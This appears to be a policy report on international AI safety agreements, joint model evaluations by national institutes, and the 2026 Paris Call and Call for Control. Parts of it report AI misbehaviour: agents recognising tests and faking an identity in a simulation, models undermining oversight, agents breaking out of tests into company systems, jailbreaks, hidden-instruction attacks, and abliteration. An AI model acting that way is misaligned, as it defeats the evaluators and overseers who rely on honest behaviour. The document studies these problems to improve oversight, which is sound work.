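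A contribution in kind avoids some of this difficulty. In 2024 AISI was to share its priority access to Britain's national AI computing resource with the Canadian institute so the two could do joint research. This was the most concrete offer in the partnership, and the 2026 announcement does not mention it.

The published British texts with Canada and Norway have no end date and no fixed review. The Norwegian and British ministers agreed only to "remain in regular contact". A drafter who wants review and exit clauses can model them on the UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, a wider agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, published by the White House, planned a working group of ministers within six months and a formal review every year, and allowed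 either side to leave with 180 days' notice.

### Which promises can be checked

An outsider can check a promise only if keeping it would leave something to see.

| Agreement | Promise | What would show that it was kept | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US, April 2024 | Run at least one joint test on a public model | A published result | Yes, most recently on Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
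| UK-Canada, May 2024 | Advance further international reports on AI risk | New editions | Yes, with many other countries |
| UK-Canada, May 2024 | Share AISI's priority access to computing | Hours used in joint research | None apparent |
| UK-Canada, May 2024 | Put measures in place for secondments | People seconded | None apparent |
| UK-Canada, May 2024 | Work toward a memorandum on AI safety | A signed memorandum | None apparent |
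| UK-Canada, October 2026 | Collaborate on interoperable security standards | A joint draft or proposal | None yet |
| UK-Canada, October 2026 | Establish regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods | Dates of meetings | None yet |
| UK-Canada, October 2026 | Improve information sharing, partly through Five Eyes channels | Little that outsiders could see | None yet |
| UK-Canada, October 2026 | Explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | A single conversation would do | Not checkable |
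| UK-Norway, November 2026 | Explore collaboration in six areas | A single conversation would do | Not checkable |

The Norwegian statement introduces its list by saying that the ministers "committed to explore" collaboration in "potential areas". This applies to every item, so firm phrases such as "strengthening cooperation between UK AISI and AI Norway" are weaker commitments than they appear.

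A checkable clause needs a named actor, a number, a date and a deliverable. Britain and Canada, for example, could have written that their institutes will complete two coordinated evaluations by the end of 2027 and publish a summary of each, rather than that they will explore such evaluations. Officials avoid such wording because missing a target is embarrassing and they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The British-American clause was a reasonable compromise because it set a low number and no date, and applied to a model that anyone could use.

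Britain and Canada have one joint result that neither text named, which is their work on the Alignment Project. The Canadian institute joined this AISI-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. AISI reported that by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, with 60 projects selected. This collaboration arguably fulfils a vaguer 2024 promise to identify other priorities for joint research.

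### What became of the UK-US memorandum

The British and American institutes soon did more than the test they had promised. According to AISI's blog, they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results in November and December 2024.

Trump took office the next month, and the American institute later became CAISI. The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes towards measurement, standards and understanding of the most advanced models. The governments did not mention the 2024 memorandum in the deal, and they stated that the deal was not meant to affect existing agreements. The memorandum may therefore still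 be in effect, though neither side seems to refer to it any more.

The testing has continued, and on 23 July 2026 CAISI (2026) published a joint evaluation with AISI of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The institutes had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the leading American models did so in about 20 cases. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

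The institutes called the results preliminary because they could run only some of their usual tests. Still, they could hardly have published joint findings within a week of the model's release unless their staff already worked together closely. It is less clear whether they still share findings on unreleased American models, because AISI's blog lists no joint report on one after o1. In September 2026 the two defence ministries also announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

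### Deals built around investment and compute

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025, a month after signing one with Britain. All three are non-binding and contain little about safety. In the British deal, cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes is the last of eight points on AI. The others include joint research programmes, space, workforce training and full-stack AI exports. The two governments used the word "safety" only in the section on nuclear energy, and they planned no joint test.

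The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) also devotes one of eight points to the institutes. The United States and Japan agreed to "refocus" the institutes' partnership on promoting innovation, and even the study of advanced models is meant "to drive continued AI adoption". The United States and South Korea agreed to cooperate on exports, safety standards and the protection of computing technology, and to link their institutes' work on measurement and standards, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. In February 2026 they agreed to form a working group to carry out the deal, as MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) reported, but no joint safety work under it appears to be public. Britain has made a similar deal with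 Japan. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* is largely about research and supply chains, and includes one sentence on the two countries' institutes cooperating through the International Network.

Supporters of such deals can point out that investment gets the attention of leaders who would not read a document on testing methods. When Britain and the United States announced their deal, technology companies pledged to invest a combined £31 billion in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure.

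But the link to trade made the British deal fragile. It was to take effect only as the two governments made "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025, three months after the signing, the United States suspended the deal because Britain would not make concessions on trade outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Talks restarted in February 2026. Kirkwood (2026) found in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still partial by late October, with disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules unresolved and some of the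 investment pledges abandoned. The deadlines for the working group and the yearly review run from the day the deal takes effect, so they probably never started.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 together while all this was unsettled, so the suspension evidently did not stop their work. A government that wants to be sure testing will continue should still put it in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over food standards can't affect it.

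### Unequal partners, reluctant companies and new governments

Some of Britain's partners had barely begun to build a testing body when they signed. When Australia agreed a memorandum with Britain on 25 May 2026, its institute was "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Germany decided on 8 June to found its institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), and issued a joint statement with Britain 22 days later. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Signing early gives a new institute methods it would otherwise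 have to invent. But a new institute can't check AISI's results or take over part of its testing, and no joint evaluation from either partnership seems to be public yet.

An unequal partnership is more likely to last if the weaker side brings something the stronger one lacks. Canada has leading AI researchers, and Norway has clean energy for data centres. Other countries could test models in languages that British staff don't speak.

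AISI's position is less secure than its partners may assume. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies hand over models and relies on their goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give AISI their new models to test, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Canada's partnership with Britain depends heavily on British testing expertise, so it loses value if AISI sees new models only after the public does.

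CAISI expanded its access in May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Microsoft made a separate agreement with AISI, so access for one institute does not automatically extend to the other. An agreement between two governments can't extend it either, because the companies are not parties to that agreement. The governments would have to get the companies' consent or pass laws that require access.

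Changes of government have so far altered these partnerships without ending them. Britain has had three prime ministers since it announced the Canadian partnership, and Canada has had two. In 2024 the two governments wrote about "AI safety" and planned research with the American institute on protecting the social systems that use AI. The 2026 announcement is mostly about "AI security", and the plan no longer includes the American institute.

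## Testing AI models together and sharing the evidence

Two competent institutes can test the same AI model and report different scores. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school arithmetic problems, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Their results differed by more than 5 percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams then shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules to extract the final number. After they corrected this, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

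Governments need to understand why their test results differ before they rely on each other's. If one institute calls a model dangerous and another calls it safe, ministers have to know whether the teams disagree about the model or only used different methods.

### Why scores differ

An evaluation consists of tasks, a way of presenting them to the model and a way of grading the answers. Testers make choices about all three, and many of those choices don't appear in the headline result.

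The prompt alone can change a score by several points. In the same 2024 pilot, the model answered questions about short texts, including some questions that had no answer. The British team gave it basic instructions and recorded a score of 73.3 out of 100. The American team gave it detailed instructions, told it to reason step by step, and recorded 82.7. Neither team made a mistake; the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a skilled user could get.

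Sampling settings control how much chance enters the model's choice of each word. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes answers more varied. Some variation remains even at zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published together in July. The guidance attributes this partly to how providers process requests in batches. The same model may also have different abilities at two providers, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power.

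Testers must make more choices when they test AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. An agent may fail because the tester withheld a tool it needed or stopped it too early.

Grading also introduces errors. People grade slowly, so institutes often use another AI model instead, and these AI graders are less reliable in some languages. One study reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured agreement between AI and human graders on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.49 when graders chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when they scored a single answer, and agreement was notably lower for Bengali and Odia.

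The July guidance recommends always grading models the same way, but it lets testers vary the prompts when they want to measure the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance.

A single choice can reverse a finding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two institutes compare models X and Y on 100 hacking tasks. Model X solves the same 40 tasks every time and never solves the other 60. Model Y has a one-in-five chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

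| Rule | Model X solves | Model Y solves | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 40 | about 20 | X is more dangerous |
| Ten attempts, and one success is enough | 40 | about 89 | Y is more dangerous |

Model Y's chance of failing a task ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so it solves about 89 of the 100 tasks within ten attempts. The ten-attempt rule is a better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the one-attempt rule is better where a failed attack raises the alarm. A minister who saw only the two headline results would conclude that one institute was wrong.

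### The International Network

Governments work on these differences mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

The Biden administration launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network lost momentum after Trump took office. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, its members had not settled who would chair it from the Paris summit in February 2025 until at least that July. In December 2025, they met in San Diego and adopted its present name, which leaves out "safety". The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best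 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The United States remains a member of the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests. So far the United States has influenced methods more than joint tests: the Network's July guidance builds on a NIST draft, but the United States did not take part in the Network's most recent joint exercise.

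### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Tasks | Arithmetic, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards; separate cyber tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
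| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, with partial repeats by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Other members' part | Advice and discussion | Translation and grading | Translation, grading and analysis |

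The institutes ran the pilot to learn how to work together, so they used three benchmarks even though they knew two were too easy to separate good models. On the multilingual benchmark, which only the American team ran, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team's worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

The language test checked whether a model's safeguards hold outside English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them on the two models, and speakers of each language judged whether the responses were acceptable. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across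 Global Languages*, reported average acceptability of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Most languages scored slightly below English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. For at least one model, only about half the responses to jailbreaks were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in their best non-English language.

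The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted responses because they included a warning. For example, when asked whether someone could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man, a model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this answer because it included a caution, while the human grader rejected it for helping with the test.

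Translation caused other problems. One prompt was meant to elicit a copyright violation involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian graders assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a violation. The institutes also took most results from a single run.

The agent test was the largest of the three and had the most problems. In the part on fraud and data leaks, an agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored malicious instructions hidden in a file, or asked for clarification about a well-intentioned but risky request. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. These rates are well below those in the language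 test, although the two tests used different models and tasks.

One AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the results, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. Random grading would disagree about half the time.

The Canadian team's Farsi results show that a safety score can mislead. The smaller model leaked sensitive information about 8 percentage points less often in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the model was less able to follow the hidden instructions and use the tools in Farsi, not more cautious. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. A government that bought a system because of such a score could find it less safe after an upgrade.

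Some failures came from the test itself. Translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which broke the tool. A few agents detected that they were in a simulation, and one then created a false identity while advising responsible use of "such simulations". Each model had one run per language, and a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks.

In the hacking part, the British, European and Australian teams changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Most made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on the text an agent could process added almost no successes. A higher temperature hurt one of the two models, but Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their statistical analysis and Model F in their summary. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. The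 number of attempts also mattered. On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of tasks, and the other did so for 57%.

Problems with the test setup also hindered the agents. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scores therefore probably understate what the agents could do.

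*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later joint exercise by the Network. Pairs of members have continued to test models together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents could do office and customer service tasks without leaking data. According to TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, a secondary account, the best model met about 85% of the criteria for correct work and 84% of those for safety, but only 40% of its runs were both fully correct and fully safe. Two institutes with identical observations could therefore publish either 84% or 40% as the result.

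### The consensus of February 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on automated evaluations, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should decide what they are measuring, and why, before they begin.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match the prompts and settings to the aim, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
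- They should check quality even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- They should estimate uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Most of the points address problems that arose in the joint exercises. They are easy to accept because none settles what score would make a model too dangerous to release. The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how standardised reports should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone.

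The July guidance is more specific. Evaluators should set aside some questions unseen, typically 20% to 30% of the total, refine their prompts on the rest, and report results from the unseen set. They should record the model version, the provider and every setting, keep full logs, and check a sample of the AI grader's verdicts against human ones. They should also look for cheating, such as a model that searches for the answers online, and for signs that a model has recognised the test.

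The guidance doesn't cover agents, tests of safeguards, or the interpretation of results. Omitting agents is the most serious gap, because the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved them. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What companies and states have to provide

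The institutes could test Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma without asking for access because the developers had published the weights. To test an unreleased model together, they need the company to give them all the same version, close to the one customers will get, with enough time and a high enough usage limit to repeat the tests. They may need a copy with its safeguards switched off to measure dangerous abilities. They also need permission to share the results with each other and to publish at least a summary.

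Companies have no general duty to agree to any of this. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later, AISI reportedly lost early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows how quickly a voluntary arrangement can change.

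The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, proposes terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these terms, evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the kind of access they had. The terms are meant for independent organisations, but a government institute could ask for the same ones. Without editorial control, an institute can't assure its partners that the company hasn't removed unwelcome results.

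To test models together, states have to supply people, computing power and a way to handle secrets. The British, European and Australian teams in the agent test allowed up to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, for each attempt. Testing one model under one setting could use nearly 3 billion tokens across 119 tasks with ten attempts at each. The teams had time to try only two variations of the prompts and two of the tools.

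The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, some cyber material, and details of how testers bypassed safeguards. So only partners with cleared staff and secure systems can work on tests involving this material. For institutes with little money, France's institute recommends first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then running a small test to see whether a larger one is worthwhile.

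A country without an institute can still download testing software, such as Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, and reuse the prompts from the language test, which Singapore put online. A university team could then check whether a model that a ministry wants to buy behaves acceptably in the national language. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions. They want more countries to have access to evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies.

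Such a country also has something to offer in return. Kenya supplied Kiswahili graders and wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test. The tasks may have been the more valuable contribution, because a partner that writes tasks can test for the risks it faces, instead of only helping to answer other countries' questions by translating and grading.

### Two shared scientific texts

The International AI Safety Report is the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The nominated advisers comment on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and his team of independent researchers decide its final content. Like the UN's scientific panel, they don't recommend particular policies.

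The latest edition, published in February 2026, concluded that AI capabilities were still improving quickly but unevenly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also found that models could more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In joint testing, two institutes that give a model the same recognisable test could therefore reach the same wrong conclusion.

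The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers what researchers should study next. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, the second of its kind, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab took part, so it includes the Chinese experts whom the Network lacks, although agreeing on research topics is easier than sharing test results.

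Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) group the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and making society more resilient. They made resilience a separate area this year because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also stress three urgent subjects:

- Misuse is growing, particularly for cyberattacks and sexual images.
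- Open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can remove their safeguards.
- Some models undermine oversight, for example by recognising tests, while developers increasingly rely on AI to supervise AI.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure that people can interrupt it.

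### Whether shared science changes policy

A sceptic could object that governments sign up to common science because they give up nothing by doing so, and then do what they had already planned. The Network's history gives this objection some support, because its members changed its name and emphasis after the American government changed, and nothing they had learned from testing required them to drop the word "safety". Bengio and colleagues concede part of the point. They call the Singapore Consensus "not a policy document", and they argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them. On sexual images of children, they consider the science comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacle.

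In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission made the clearest recent demand for stronger rules, calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into companies' systems, and those events are a more likely cause than the shared scientific reports.

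The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the Network's recommendations, since it requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. But the code dates from 2025, before the Network published its consensus, so the code may have influenced the consensus rather than the reverse. The Network's guidance also drew on an American document, a draft from NIST.

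The best-documented effect of joint testing is on the institutes' own methods. After the language test, they used two AI graders instead of one, kept the AI verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet, and recorded more about the quality of each answer. Better tests can help a government that wants to act, as the quick joint evaluation of Kimi K3 showed. But no government appears to have delayed or restricted a model because of a Network exercise. The institutes designed the exercises to improve their methods rather than to judge the models.

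## Agreeing joint commitments and checking that they are kept

When a problem involves too many parties for an agreement between two governments, diplomats often use a joint declaration, a short text that many governments sign, sometimes alongside companies. Negotiators can finish one in weeks because it is non-binding. But the signatories can have different ideas of what they promised, so anyone who has to carry out or judge a declaration should read it sentence by sentence.

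### How to read a declaration

Checking a joint commitment starts with identifying who made it. Declarations often switch between "we", "policy makers" and "developers", which makes it hard to hold any one party responsible. The next thing to check is the verb. "Commit" and "agree" are about as strong as a non-binding text gets. Signatories who "recognise" or "acknowledge" something are stating an opinion, which doesn't require them to act. Those who say they will "explore" an idea keep their word by considering it, even if they end up rejecting it.

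A joint commitment is also easier to check when it has a deadline and a visible result, as in an agreement between two governments, and when someone has the job of checking it. Most declarations lack at least one of these. Small qualifying phrases matter too, because a party that promises to act "where appropriate" usually decides when that is.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the list with the most governments. The list includes nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI,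 OpenAI and Synthesia).

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day earlier, lists only six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists ten companies, because it includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and also names four research and civil society groups. The Canadian page describes the list as open and still being updated, which probably explains the missing governments but not why Sakana AI is absent from the later list. The Dutch text and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text does not. The omission may be left over from an earlier draft, but that list of areas is the only place where the word appears.

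According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the published lists. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but the list of signatories does not support this.

| Promise | Who makes it | Verb | Main limit | What would show that it was kept |
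|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | No minimum content | A published framework |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared repository | Everyone | "agree" | "Non-sensitive" findings only | A public repository with results in it |
| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards | Everyone | "commit" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise | An authority's published findings |
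| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No promise to legislate | A bill or a law |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit" | No minimum level of detail | A document with each release |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers | "commit" | "Where appropriate" and in line with existing practices | Evaluators' own accounts of their access |
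| Install mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "commit" | Only operations within their control | An outside test of the mechanism |
| Address the removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | "acknowledge" | No action named | Nothing in particular |
| Strengthen the reporting of serious incidents | Everyone | "recognize the value" | No duty to report any incident | Nothing in particular |
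| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | "commit" | No protection specified beyond the channel | A working channel in each country |

None of these promises has a deadline. The signatories planned no follow-up meeting and gave nobody the job of checking that the promises are kept. They also left "frontier models" undefined, so it is unclear whether companies such as Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other developers' models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video, count as developers of frontier models.

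The promise to publish findings may be the most useful, because anyone can check whether a repository exists, and a standard format would make scores easier to compare. But whoever runs an evaluation decides which findings are too sensitive to publish, and results on weapons and cyberattacks are the most likely to be left out. The signatories expect the International Network to help make results comparable. That would require American cooperation, because the United States belongs to the Network, though it did not sign the Call.

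The declaration's toughest-sounding line, "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", is only as strict as the standards a national authority has adopted, and many have adopted none for frontier models. The line adds little in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, where the government's testing scheme is voluntary.

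Two qualifications weaken the promise on independent evaluation. The developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the second qualification, OpenAI and Anthropic could describe their reported refusal to let AISI test new models as an existing practice, even though the British government signed the same declaration.

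The clause on shutdown covers training and internal use as well as public products. This is an improvement, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer were still under evaluation. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. However, a developer can't shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published, and Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs have published some of theirs. For open models, the developers only acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

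The signatories also didn't agree on when a developer has to use its shutdown mechanism, and Stanciuc notes that they set no shared risk limits. A company could therefore build an effective shutdown mechanism, not use it during a dangerous training run, and still have kept its promise. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the Call too weak.

In the Call's opening sentence on incidents, all signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Further down, they only recognise the value of common incident categories, timely reports and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Scott (2026), *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, summarises the Call for Canadian readers and says the companies have committed to "providing early warnings". That is a fair reading of the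 opening sentence but overstates the rest. A real duty to warn would specify which incidents count, which government to contact and within how many hours.

The governments' firmest promise was to give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Some signatories may already have kept part of this promise, because the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for reports about AI developers in November 2025. But a channel alone doesn't protect anyone's job: if an engineer in San Francisco reports a concern to a French official, only American law can stop the engineer's employer from firing them. The companies only recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

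An official who wants to hold the other signatories to the Paris Call will have to supply the dates and measures it lacks. One easy way is to save every safety document the companies published by 9 November 2026, then compare them with what is public a year later. The official can also ask each government for the address of its whistleblower channel and the name of the office that reads the reports. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), the British government wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. It could use its G20 presidency to ask the signatories for a first progress report.

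### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a shorter appeal as leaders gathered at the United Nations. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) also gives 21 countries, but the total is 21 only if the Commission is counted as a country.

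The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China are also missing from this list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time that France was missing too, although Macron's guests later cited the Call approvingly in their own declaration. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are the only countries on both lists of signatories.

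The leaders mostly ask others to act. They call on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", so The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described them as urging binding measures. Only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory, and many of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law, but none promised to. The leaders also ask governments and regional organisations, including their own, to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get trusted evaluations, but they set no date for any of this.

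Their third request is the most ambitious. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" with three powers, and each raises a question the leaders left open:

- **Setting standards.** The institution would decide how developers should test and secure frontier models. The leaders don't say whether states would have to adopt its standards or could ignore them.
- **Enabling verification.** Someone would check that a company or state had done what it reported, for example by repeating a test on the same model. "Enable" could mean sending inspectors, or only publishing methods for national institutes to use.
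- **Convening states when capability thresholds are crossed.** Governments would agree in advance on a level of ability that triggers a meeting, much as a certain river level triggers a flood warning. The leaders don't say what the meeting could decide.

The threshold would be the hardest part to write. Suppose governments agreed to meet once a model could complete the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts. A rule that required only one success would have made them meet in July, but a rule that required success in half the attempts would not have. Governments would also need to know about unreleased models, so they would depend on the developers, or on the American and Chinese governments, to tell them.

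The Call for Control uses the weak verb "explore" for this large idea, while the Paris Call uses "commit" for several smaller ones. Negotiators often make this trade because a government that would refuse to create an inspectorate may agree to discuss one. The Paris Call no longer includes the institution as a separate proposal.

Neither declaration mentions human rights. The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted AI to comply with international law, which includes human rights law, but their concrete requests all concern frontier models. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 had at least affirmed their commitment to international human rights, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

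### What companies did after Seoul

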